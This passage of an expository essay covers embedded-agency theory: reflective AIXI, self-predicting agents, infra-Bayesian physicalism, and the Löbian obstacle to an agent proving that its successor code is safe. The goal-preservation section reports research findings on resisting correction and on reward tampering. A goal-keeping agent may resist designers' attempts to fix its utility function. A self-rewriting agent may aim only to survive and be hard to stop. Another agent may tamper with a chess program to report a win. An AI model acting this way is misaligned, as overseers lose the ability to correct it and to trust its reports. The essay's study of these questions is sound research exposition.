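Reflective AIXI extends this to actions. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that the best agent for this class of environments can run on an oracle machine. A reflective AIXI's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain another reflective AIXI. Game theorists had long looked for a rich class of strategies with this property, so that each player's beliefs give some weight to what the others really do. They say such beliefs contain a "grain of truth".

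Surprisingly, a computer can approximate one of these oracles. Leike and colleagues do this with a search. At stage *k*, the search assigns each of the first *k* questions a trial probability of a yes, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the machines for *k* steps and rejects any set of answers that already breaks a rule. A set that survives becomes the starting point for a finer one at stage *k* + 1, and if no finer set survives, the search goes back. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search returns to any stage only finitely often and the answers eventually settle. The search always has provisional answers, and each eventually gets as close to correct as anyone likes, but nobody can tell when that has happened.

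Computability theorists call this limit computability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that ordinary AIXI is not even limit computable, though a version that comes within a chosen margin of the best expected reward is. Reflective AIXI thus has a richer class of hypotheses and is in one respect easier to compute. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

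An agent can act badly even when the truth is among its hypotheses. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two reflective agents play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Each starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever. Since both win some of the time, neither ever experiments, and they never reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this approach equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) fills gaps in the 2016 argument and extends the oracle beyond machines that print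 only 0 and 1.

Reflective AIXI removes the first difficulty only where other agents are concerned. It can represent a rival exactly as powerful as itself, and an anvil that crushes the rival. It cannot represent an anvil crushing itself, because its own actions still enter each hypothesis from outside, as they do for AIXI. It also rules out one idea from the debate about death, which was to treat any shortfall in the forecasts' total probability as the chance of dying. When a machine might stop printing, the oracle assigns the missing probability to an output of 0 or 1, so the forecasts always add up to 100%. Reflective AIXI also keeps the fixed bridge rule, and, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor note, the real world contains no reflective oracles.

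### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), introduced, forecasts its own later actions, where AIXI takes for granted that they will be the best available. It keeps one weighted mixture of hypotheses about the environment, as AIXI does, and a second mixture of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The second mixture learns from the agent's own record of what it has done. Self-AIXI's choice after a history *h* is

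$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where *Q* is the expected future reward if the agent takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as the policy mixture *ζ* predicts, in the environments that the mixture *ξ* predicts. The agent optimises only the present step. Each choice is at least as good as the predicted behaviour, and the policy mixture learns from it, so the predictions improve too.

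Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the moves its own search would select. They were not trying to solve naturalized induction. In their experiments, a small approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others. They also proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI if a technical condition holds, which they conjecture but do not prove. The result also requires the agent's own policy to be in the mixture. They gave no large class of policies with this property, but reflective oracles supply one.

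In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) thinks the technical condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. He gives the example of an agent that can stay on its island, or jump into the sea and then either swim to a better island or sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, the better island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and swim. A self-predicting agent that gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming values the jump at 0.4, so it stays and never learns that it is an excellent swimmer.

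The same self-doubt helps when the danger is real. Suppose a robot that cleans up a nuclear site has to decide whether to enter a room where radiation flips bits in its processor. Cleaning the room is worth 1, but half the time the robot malfunctions inside and does damage worth −3. AIXI expects to behave properly on every visit, so it values entry at 1 and keeps going back. An agent that has learned to predict its own actions values entry at (1 − 3)/2 = −1 and stays out. AIXI has the same problem here as when it learned nothing from a magnet held near its processor. Wyeth prefers this kind of example to Soares's game with the heat-sensitive prize box. He argues that an approximation to AIXI that controls its own computations would learn how they affect the thermometer, but would never learn from experience that heat corrupts its decisions.

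Wyeth proposes an agent called self-reflective AIXI, which uses a single mixture over both actions and percepts, a reflective oracle and one-step planning. It resembles joint AIXI, but its choices come from a machine of the kind its hypotheses describe, so the usual guarantees of learning apply. Wyeth also tried to prove that such an agent acts almost optimally if it is confident enough about its future choices, but he has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. It remains unclear whether an agent can trust itself enough to swim and still learn to avoid the radioactive room.

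Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google develop the idea furthest in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, made up of the agent's policy and its environment. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. The agent's own actions can be evidence about the rest of the world, whereas Self-AIXI starts by treating its policy and its environment as independent.

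This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an environment much larger than an agent might contain copies of it. Suppose two factories run the same controller, and each copy must decide whether to cooperate with the other. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A controller that is 90% sure the other will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from refusing, so it cooperates. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, recommends refusing, because neither controller's choice affects the other's and refusing yields more whatever the other does.

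Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs about similarity follow from the preference for simple hypotheses. Describing a universe with two unrelated controllers of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits. If the controllers are identical, the description needs only 1,000 bits and a short instruction to use the same controller twice. The agent therefore gives the second universe far more weight at the start, although evidence can reverse this. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind settle into what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices match those of others. The proof does not resolve the old dispute in decision theory over whether an agent ought to treat its own choice as evidence about what others will choose.

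These agents can appear in their own hypotheses and can learn that their hardware changes what they do, but they receive percepts as a separate stream of symbols. A hypothesis may describe the factory down to its atoms, but it must still output the percept as symbols, and the agent cannot ask which atoms make up that percept.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, addresses that last question. Her hypotheses specify which physical histories are compatible with which outputs of programs, including the agent's own program. An agent can be uncertain about these outputs as well as about physics, because it has not had time to run most programs.

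Suppose a lamp on the factory wall is lit, and *R* is a program that outputs 0 or 1. The controller has not run *R* and does not know the output. One hypothesis is that the lamp is wired to a computer that runs *R*, and the other is that the lamp is always on.

| Hypothesis | Allowed combinations | Outputs of *R* that fit a lit lamp | Must this world be running *R*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | 0 with lamp off, 1 with lamp on | 1 | Yes |
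| Always on | 0 with lamp on, 1 with lamp on | 0 or 1 | No |

Kosoy's bridge transform turns a hypothesis of this kind into a statement about which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical world could not have been just as it is had the program's output been different. The wired world meets this condition for *R*, so it carries information about *R*'s output and counts as running *R*. The other world does not count as running *R*, because the lamp would be lit whatever *R*'s output was.

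The transform also serves as a bridge hypothesis. The controller has observed a reading of 80 if the universe is running the controller's program with 80 as its input. No extra code is needed to pick out a memory chip, because the physics and the program together determine which events count as observations. The theory can also express the result of dropping the anvil, since a universe with a crushed computer no longer runs the program.

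An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. Economists call this kind of unquantified doubt Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

Ordinary probabilities would make the bridge transform useless. Suppose a hypothesis gives *R*'s two possible outputs, 0 and 1, a 50% probability each and says that the lamp is always on. The transform checks whether the output makes a difference by replacing every 0 with a 1 and testing whether the hypothesis still allows the result. The output is now 1 with a probability of 100%, but the hypothesis allows only 50%, so the test fails and *R* counts as running even though nothing in the world depends on it. Certainty about the output causes the same problem, so every universe would count as running 2 + 2, because the only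 possible answer is 4. A hypothesis that allows every probability from 0% to 100% passes the test, because 100% is one of them.

An agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own future actions. Otherwise its hypotheses would already rule out most of the policies it is comparing, and the formalism would treat those policies as leading to a perfect outcome, which Kosoy calls "Nirvana".

Sets also offer a new way to handle the loss of realizability. A set might contain every world in which valve 4 sticks at high pressure, however else those worlds differ. The true world can be in that set even if the agent could never describe that world in full. Kosoy argues that any theory of an agent inside its universe needs something like this, because the agent cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

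The theory's most disputed feature is monotonicity, the condition that an agent's values never treat a universe as worse for running more programs. Values must meet this condition to have their intended effect, because the bridge transform can show that a universe must be running a program but can never show that it isn't. With the lamp that is always on, the list containing both outputs, 0 and 1, passes the test, but so does the shorter list containing only 1, on which *R* counts as running. An agent that judges by the worst case would therefore assume that any program it dislikes is running everywhere, so the dislike could never influence its choices.

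That is hard to accept if some of those programs amount to minds. The agent could not prefer an empty universe to one that runs a simulation of a person in agony, though many people would. The condition follows from combining worst-case judgement with how the transform works, so dropping it requires changing one of the two.

The theory covers all three difficulties in principle, but it is a definition, not a method a computer could follow in practice. Twenty programs with two possible outputs each give about a million combinations, and the transform has to consider every way of exchanging one combination for another.

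### A model smaller than the agent

Real agents have limited memory, and that memory is part of the world they model. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, too few to give each state of a 1,001-bit world its own record. An agent's behaviour is limited too. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent through its own changes of state. It measures an agent's abilities by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output from a given input. By this measure, a fixed program of 1,000 bits can never respond to its input with more than 1,000 bits of complexity.

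Short descriptions help a reasoner work within limited memory. The rule of the eight-cell world fit in eight bits, and a program can contain its own complete source code. Time is the greater obstacle, because a controller that simulated itself to predict its next decision would also have to simulate that simulation, and so on without end, so it would never reach the decision.

Jessica Taylor, who helped develop reflective oracles, has pointed out that a bounded inductor does far more computation than any of its hypotheses can. If the inductor runs every hypothesis of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps, its own computation takes roughly 2ˡ × *t* steps, but a hypothesis about the inductor has only *t* steps to model it. Increasing *t* doesn't change this ratio of 2ˡ, which is about a trillion for 40-bit hypotheses.

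A reflective oracle hides this gap because a hypothesis can get the agent's exact action probabilities from it without computing them. As Taylor notes, the oracle even lets a weak agent see the choices of a much more capable one, and it doesn't show how the weak agent could do this with limited computing power.

One way around the problem is to predict the quantity of interest directly and ignore the agent. The controller might find in its records that the cabinet warms up after long planning runs, and it could use this pattern to predict the temperature without modeling its planning code. Taylor accepts that this is not a bad way to predict some things. This approach fails when the result depends on a part of the code that has not yet run, such as a branch that opens valve 4 only in an emergency. The controller would then have to work out from the code what that branch does, without running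 it.

Wyeth now doubts that the theory of AIXI can address limited computation directly, since an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a notepad. He also thinks MIRI's researchers set a very high bar when they ask for a full theory of embedded agents, because even an approximate theory of how to reason well on limited hardware would in practice solve AI. A hypothesis can still be useful without reproducing every step of the agent's computation. A few lines of code might show that the controller always stops planning when the cabinet reaches 60 degrees, however long its plans are. Taylor expects that a theory of how a short computation can reach reliable conclusions about a much longer one would solve a large part of both naturalized induction and Vingean reflection. The controller needs such conclusions both to model itself and to judge new code that will run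 the factory for ten years.

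## Vingean reflection and the obstacle from Löb's theorem

### Approving code in advance

The new code will run the factory for ten years, and the controller has to decide today whether to approve it. Under the Vingean principle, the controller can't predict the code's every move, so it has to base its decision on general grounds.

Fallenstein and Soares note in the abstract of their 2015 report that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not respect this limit. The textbook way to evaluate a plan with many decisions is backward induction, which works out what the agent would choose at the last decision and then moves back one decision at a time. To value the new code this way, the controller would have to work out the new code's choice at every point. With five valves, each open or shut, there are 32 possible settings each minute and about 10¹⁵ possible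 sequences in ten minutes. AIXI performs this kind of calculation for every future up to its horizon, which is one reason it is a poor model of an agent with a smarter successor.

Deep Blue's programmers relied instead on the rule by which it chose its moves. Such a program searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move whose worst outcome has the highest score. If three moves have worst outcomes of 2, 5 and −1, it plays the one with 5. The same rule applies to positions nobody has seen, so it supports what Yudkowsky calls a "well-justified but abstract belief" that Deep Blue was trying to win. If a bug had made it play the lowest-scoring move, a programmer could have found the bug by reading the code, without predicting any games.

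Formal work on the problem turns this into a rule about language. A quantifier is a phrase such as "for all" or "there is", and the rule is that an agent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The controller might try to prove

$$\forall r\,\forall c\;\big(\mathrm{New}(r)=c\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{Safe}(r,c)\big)$$

which means that for every set of gauge readings *r* and every command *c*, if the new code responds to *r* with *c*, then *c* is safe at *r*. It may not rely on a list of the form "at these readings the new code opens valve 2, at those it shuts valve 5". Such a list would be hopeless anyway. Twenty gauges with 100 possible readings each give 10⁴⁰ combinations.

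A proof about all of them can still be short. Suppose the last few lines of the new code block any command to open valve 4 when the acid gauge reads above 90. Then the controller can prove, without analyzing the planner that comes before those lines, that the new code never opens valve 4 above 90. Soares and Fallenstein give a military version of this easy case, a drone whose makers verify that it obeys certain rules of engagement, and contrast it with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. No short list of forbidden commands captures what the general should do, and its value lies in strategies nobody thought of. The controller has the same difficulty when it tries to prove that the new code "keeps the acid in the tank for ten years while making as many good parts as possible".

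### Keeping a goal is a separate problem

Vingean reflection is easy to confuse with the question of whether a self-modifying agent would want to keep its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that its conclusion depends on how the agent values the future.

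In their model, the agent chooses two things at each turn: an action in the world, and either the policy or the utility function it will have at the next turn. It can make any rewrite at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real agent could do. If *h* is the history so far, the value of a choice *a* is

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(h')+\gamma\,V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\big]$$

Here *h*′ is the history after the next percept, *u*ₜ is the agent's present utility function, *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1, and *V* is the value of everything that follows if the agent's next policy, *π*ₜ₊₁, selects its actions. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that uses this formula realistic. A hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep selecting its actions, however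 it rewrites itself.

Suppose the controller can get 0.7 utility per turn by running the factory well. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted total is 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 7. The controller discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every outcome. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to prefer one valve setting to another, and it would get perhaps 0.1 per turn as measured by its current utility function.

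| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | The present one | 7 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 7 | 1.6 |

The hedonistic controller makes the rewrite. At worst, according to Everitt and colleagues, it then aims only to survive so it can keep receiving perfect scores, and it may be hard to stop. The ignorant controller is indifferent to the rewrite and might damage its own planning code by accident. Agents built on the Cartesian model are typically ignorant, because in that model no action can affect the agent itself. Only the realistic controller has a reason to keep its goal unchanged.

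Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself also acts optimally by the original utility function in every situation that actually arises. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That result is much less reassuring because it also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent has many harmful optimal policies too, and its calculations give it no reason to choose the harmless one.

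An agent that keeps its goal can cause problems for its designers. If they gave it the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they made it sometimes try random actions to learn, it may remove that habit, because each random action lowers its expected score. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable if it wants to think the way it currently thinks, so an agent that would stop itself from exploring is not reflectively stable. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for winning at chess. If it is realistic, it won't redefine winning, since its future self would then play badly, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win.

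The realistic formula includes the value of letting the next policy take over, and the theorem assumes that the agent knows this value. Finding it is the problem of Vingean reflection. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the consequences of each rewrite, and they list dropping this assumption as an important next step. A controller without this knowledge could copy its utility function exactly into the new code and still install a planner that overlooks a sticking valve, so its successor would flood the factory floor despite having the right goal.

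### Why ask for a proof

The controller could run the new code on a thousand simulated days and install it if nothing went wrong. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argues that testing is not enough for the parts of an agent that could cause a catastrophe, such as the code that represents its goals, because the risk accumulates over many rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, an agent that makes 100 of them has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. Better tests that cut the risk to 0.1% would only delay the problem, since the agent would face about the same odds over 1,000 rewrites.

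Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way. If the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, however many proofs the agent writes, so it takes the risk of false axioms only once. The agent could also prove the wrong thing, for instance if its definition of "safe" left out the acid fumes. Yudkowsky thinks such reasoning suits computer chips unusually well, because they are among the few physical objects whose behaviour can be predicted almost perfectly from rules. He recommends something like proof only for certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development. People already take similar care when failure would do serious harm, and Soares and Fallenstein give the example of autopilot software.

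In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs able to inspect and change themselves should have to attach a proof to each change. She argues that progress in software verification and large language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

One commenter on the 2013 announcement objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, from a chess program that tunes its own weights to the Chinese economy, so work on any one was very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that researchers have to start with a definite model before they can say exactly what it fails to do. AIXI had been useful in this way because it let critics state the anvil problem precisely. He also compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. He said that such a description is very far from building Deep Blue, but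 that someone who can't give one is confused about chess.

This is a good defence of the model as a way to find problems, but it doesn't show that those problems will affect the agents people build. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can be certain the chess comparison holds.

### The missing step

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents are called tiling agents because they are supposed to approve successors very similar to themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor. Research on the topic has continued since the 2013 draft. The *Tiling Agents* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research first appeared, lists a new result from May 2025.

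In the simplest attempt to build one, the controller and its new code both work in a formal system *F*, as before. Each takes an action only if it has a proof in *F* that the action leads to *G*, the statement that the acid stays in the tank. The new code is faster and much better at finding proofs. Logicians write □*φ* for "*F* proves *φ*".

Installing the new code is itself an action, so the controller needs a proof that it leads to *G*. It begins by reading the new code, and it can easily establish line 1:

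1. For every action *b*, if the new code takes *b*, then □(*b* leads to *G*).
2. For every action *b*, if the new code takes *b*, then *b* leads to *G*.

Line 2 is what it needs. The two lines differ only by the box, and most people would drop the box without noticing. Strictly, though, the controller needs one more premise to get from one line to the other:

3. For every action *b*, if □(*b* leads to *G*), then *b* leads to *G*.

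In words, line 3 means that whatever *F* proves about what leads to *G* is true.

The controller does not need line 3 to accept a proof it can check. If the new code has already proved that opening valve 2 leads to *G*, the controller can check each step and reach the same conclusion itself. But the new code's future proofs do not exist yet, and checking them all in advance would mean doing the work the controller is delegating. It has to accept those proofs without checking them, which requires a general statement like line 3.

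### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if *F* proves □*φ* → *φ* ("if *φ* is provable, then *φ* is true"), then *F* already proves *φ*, so the implication adds nothing new.

His proof uses three facts about provability. First, if *F* proves a statement, then *F* also proves that it does so, because checking a proof is mechanical and *F* can prove the result of a mechanical check. Second, if *F* proves both "*φ* implies *ψ*" and *φ*, then it proves *ψ*, and *F* can prove this about itself, since joining the two proofs and adding one line gives a proof of *ψ*. Third, *F* can prove the general version of the first fact, □*φ* → □□*φ*.

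The argument also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Because arithmetic can encode sentences as numbers, there is a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *F* proves this sentence, then *φ*". More exactly, *F* proves

$$L\;\leftrightarrow\;(\Box L\rightarrow\varphi)$$

Now assume that *F* proves □*φ* → *φ*, and let *φ* be the claim that opening valve 4 at a reading of 95 leads to *G*.

1. *F* proves □*L* → □*φ*. If there is a proof of *L*, there is also a proof of □*L* → *φ*, since *L* is equivalent to it. There is a proof of □*L* too, because *F* can check the proof of *L*. Together they make a proof of *φ*. *F* can go through this reasoning itself.
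2. *F* proves □*L* → *φ*. This follows from step 1 and the assumption that □*φ* → *φ*.
3. *F* proves *L*, because step 2 is exactly what *L* amounts to.
4. *F* proves □*L*, because it can check the proof it has just produced.
5. *F* proves *φ*, from steps 2 and 4.

The argument used only the assumption that if *φ* has a proof, then *φ* is true. It used no facts about valve 4, the gauge or the acid, so it would have worked equally well if opening the valve at 95 emptied the tank onto the floor.

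Line 3 makes that assumption for every action at once. If *F* proved line 3, it would also prove that every action leads to *G*, including opening all the valves and going offline. The controller would then approve the new code, but also anything else. If *F* does not prove line 3, the controller cannot finish the argument and has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

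Gödel's second theorem is a special case. If *φ* is the false statement 0 = 1, then □*φ* → *φ* amounts to "*F* does not prove that 0 = 1", which means that *F* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, *F* can prove this only if it also proves that 0 = 1.

Every action the new code takes may still be safe, and *F* may never prove anything false. The engineers may even know this, but the controller can't show it by the only kind of argument it accepts.

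### The same gap with probabilities in the model

A controller that deals only in certainties about *G* is a crude model, and the obstacle may come from that crudeness. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, tested a version that maximises expected utility in an uncertain world. Their agent has a simple fallback, a default action for each observation, and a clever component called the suggester, which it doesn't fully trust. The suggester may propose a different action, but it must supply a proof that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

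Suppose the controller's fallback is to run the line slowly, worth 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The suggester proposes installing a new agent of the same design, with a better fallback worth 0.45 and a better suggester. There is a 1% chance that something destroys the computer during the change, an outcome worth 0. The model has a special term for this possibility, so it can represent the anvil. Even if the new agent only ever followed its fallback, the rewrite would be worth 0.99 × 0.45, or about 0.446, which is more than the current fallback's 0.42.

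The last thing to prove is that the new agent's suggester won't make things worse. The new agent departs from its fallback only with a proof that the departure is at least as good. To prove the seemingly obvious conclusion, the controller has to go from "there will be a proof that it is at least as good" to "it will be at least as good", which is line 3 again. Fallenstein and Soares show that the rest of the argument goes through. They need two assumptions about the environment, that the action installs the new agent and that the new fallback is no worse than the old, and one about logic. Only the assumption about logic fails. If the controller's system satisfied it, Löb's theorem would yield a proof that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, and so that the new fallback is the worst possible policy.

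Replacing only the suggester and keeping the old proof checker does not help. The old checker would still check each later proof, but the controller chooses its current action partly for its later consequences, and it doesn't yet know which proofs the checker will accept. In this model, the controller has as much difficulty justifying trust in its own unchanged code as in a successor's.

Giving the controller line 3 as an axiom would make its system inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that contains the axiom "whatever this very system proves is true" proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares describe what an agent with such an axiom might do even if it never noticed the contradiction. Its only goal is for someone to press a button at some point, no matter when. It reasons that if it does not press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have proved that the button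 will get pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

They call this the procrastination paradox. It arises because the agent has too much confidence in its own later reasoning, and it involves no valves, probabilities or self-referential sentences. An agent that uses ordinary set theory without the axiom can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the obstacle as partly a protection. Any way around it must let the controller approve good successors but not endless delay.

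### Ten levels of trust

Some approvals are easy to get. Suppose that everything the original system, *F*₀, proves is true. We can form a new system, *F*₁, by adding axioms stating that whatever *F*₀ proves is true. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the new axioms are about what *F*₀ proves, not what *F*₁ proves. Adding axioms for the truth of whatever *F*₁ proves gives *F*₂, and we can continue in the same way up to *F*₁₀.

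A controller that uses *F*₁₀ can approve new code that uses *F*₉. If the box stands for "*F*₉ proves", the controller can prove line 3, and the rest of the argument follows. The new code can approve a successor that uses *F*₈, and so on. The tenth successor uses *F*₀ and can't approve a successor by this method. Fallenstein and Soares work through a version that starts with seven levels and allows seven rewrites, and they do not find it satisfactory.

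Starting at a higher level only delays the end. One can even define a system that contains the axioms of every numbered level, so that a controller using it could approve a successor at any level. But the controller has to pick a particular level, such as one million or one trillion, and the count runs down from there as before.

The successors also lose the ability to prove some theorems. One well-known example concerns a game in which Hercules cuts heads off a hydra, a branching tree that grows new copies of its branches after each cut. Hercules always wins eventually, however badly he plays. If *F*₀ is Peano arithmetic, it can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove it for all hydras at once. *F*₁ can, because it can prove that *F*₀ has a proof for each height, and its new axioms imply that all those proofs are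 right. Every successor down to *F*₁ could therefore certify that a program that plays this game always stops, but *F*₀ could not.

The countdown need not stop a real agent from improving itself many times. If the controller has to justify leaving its own code in charge once a second, ten levels last ten seconds, but a trillion last more than 31,000 years, and a computer can store the number one trillion in 40 bits. The new code can also be a far better planner than the old while using a slightly weaker logic, since most of what a factory needs does not depend on the highest levels. The countdown is still a poor solution, because the number of levels has nothing to do with the factory. If two pieces of code controlled the valves identically, the controller could approve one and not the other because of a counter. It could never approve an exact copy of itself, even though that is the one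 successor whose reasoning it has no special reason to doubt.

### What the obstacle depends on

Applying Löb's theorem to agents requires assumptions that a designer could reject. One is that an agent may act only on what it has proved. If the engineers believe that *F* is sound, they could instead give the controller a standing order to install any code that acts only on proofs in *F*. The controller would then not need to prove line 3. This works for successors the engineers had in mind, but it leaves the controller without instructions for a design they never considered, such as one spread over many computers with no single part that makes the decisions. A self-improving agent might well come up with such a design.

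An agent could also settle for high confidence instead of proof, which may be the natural solution but does not automatically work. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over to early systems that assign probabilities to logical statements. One such system, which Paul Christiano and his colleagues designed partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

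The obstacle also requires *F* to be strong enough for a certain amount of arithmetic. Without that, the sentence *L* might not exist, and *F* might be unable to check its own proofs. Löb's theorem wouldn't apply to a system that could only compare gauge readings with fixed limits. But such a system couldn't express the claim that the new code acts only on proofs, so the controller couldn't use it to judge the new code.

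Finally, the argument assumes that the controller and the new code use the same system. Giving the new code a weaker system leads to the countdown. Giving it a stronger one seems to make matters worse, because if the controller can prove that the stronger system includes everything in *F*, then trusting it means trusting *F* too, and Löb's theorem applies again. But this depends on what the controller can prove, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that exploit what an agent cannot prove about its successors' systems to let it approve an endless series of successors.

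## Logical systems that let an agent approve its successor

The controller could not approve its new code because it lacked line 3, the general statement that whatever *F* proves about the acid is true. Löb's theorem rules out line 3 only in that exact form. Logicians have tried several substitutes that would let each agent in an endless sequence approve the next while still acting only on proofs.

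### Trust at an unspecified level

The countdown from ten runs out because the controller has to pick a level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes a way to avoid picking one. They call it parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique in which the same code works for many types of data. The controller's system gets a new symbol, *K*, which stands for some whole number, but no axiom gives its value. In place of line 3, the system has this axiom for every statement *φ*:

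$$K>0\;\wedge\;\Box\varphi(K)\;\rightarrow\;\varphi(K-1)$$

If the system proves a statement about *K*, and *K* is not zero, then the same statement is true of *K* − 1. The provability box refers to the system that contains the axiom, so the controller and the new code can use the same system.

Let *φ*(*K*) be the statement that the acid stays in the tank under the code now in charge and its next *K* replacements. The new code acts only if it has proved this about itself. The controller uses the axiom to conclude that the acid will stay in the tank under the new code and its next *K* − 1 replacements. Since the new code is the controller's first replacement, this covers all *K* replacements that the controller's proof about itself must cover. The controller must also check the case *K* = 0, which concerns only its own remaining time in charge. The new code can later approve its own successor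 by the same argument.

Löb's derivation fails at step 2, which needs □*φ* → *φ* with the same *φ* on both sides. The new axiom changes *K* to *K* − 1 between the two sides. A statement like 0 = 1 doesn't mention *K*, so the axiom leaves it unchanged, but the axiom applies only if *K* is above zero, which the system can't prove.

People outside the system can see that the axiom is safe. If *K* is 0, the axiom has no effect, so all the system's theorems are true for *K* = 0. If *K* is 1, the axiom relies only on the theorems being true for 0, as already shown, and so on upward. In effect, this is the earlier countdown with its starting level unspecified. The drawback is that the goal has to mention *K*. The controller proves that the acid is safe for *K* replacements, and only someone outside the system can conclude that it is safe for any number of them.

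### A version that a computer has checked

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, built a related construction in HOL4, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. HOL4 uses higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as objects. Fallenstein and Kumar prove their theorems in an outer copy of this logic, which contains an inner copy in the form of a formal description of the same logic.

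Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that whatever the inner logic proves is true under every interpretation that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that connect the meaning of an inner statement to its outer counterpart. The resulting tool takes almost any statement and produces a theorem of the form "if the inner logic proves this, then it is true". It works even for false statements, for which the theorem guarantees that the inner logic will never prove them.

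Löb's theorem permits the outer logic to trust the inner one because the outer logic also assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. A collection that large can contain a whole model of set theory, in which the inner logic can be interpreted. But each such cardinal allows only one step of trust. An outer logic that assumes four nested cardinals can trust an inner logic that assumes three, so the countdown returns, with one fewer cardinal at each step.

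Fallenstein and Kumar avoid this by replacing the number with a variable, *t*. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself, including the part that approves replacements. It installs version *v* only with a proof that, for every *t*, if there are *t* nested cardinals, then *v* and the versions it permits behave safely for *t* updates. Suppose we assume three nested cardinals and want to show that the original system is safe for three updates. The outer logic can rely on an inner proof that assumes two, so *v* is safe for two updates, and installing *v* was the first of the three. The number of cardinals and the number of updates drop by one together, so one proof covers every *t*, and *v* can use the same method to approve its own replacement.

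The people who install the first system have to assume that *t* nested cardinals exist for every *t*. Testing the factory provides no evidence for or against this assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar show that it would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often make. They left the use of their tool in a working self-modifying system to future work.

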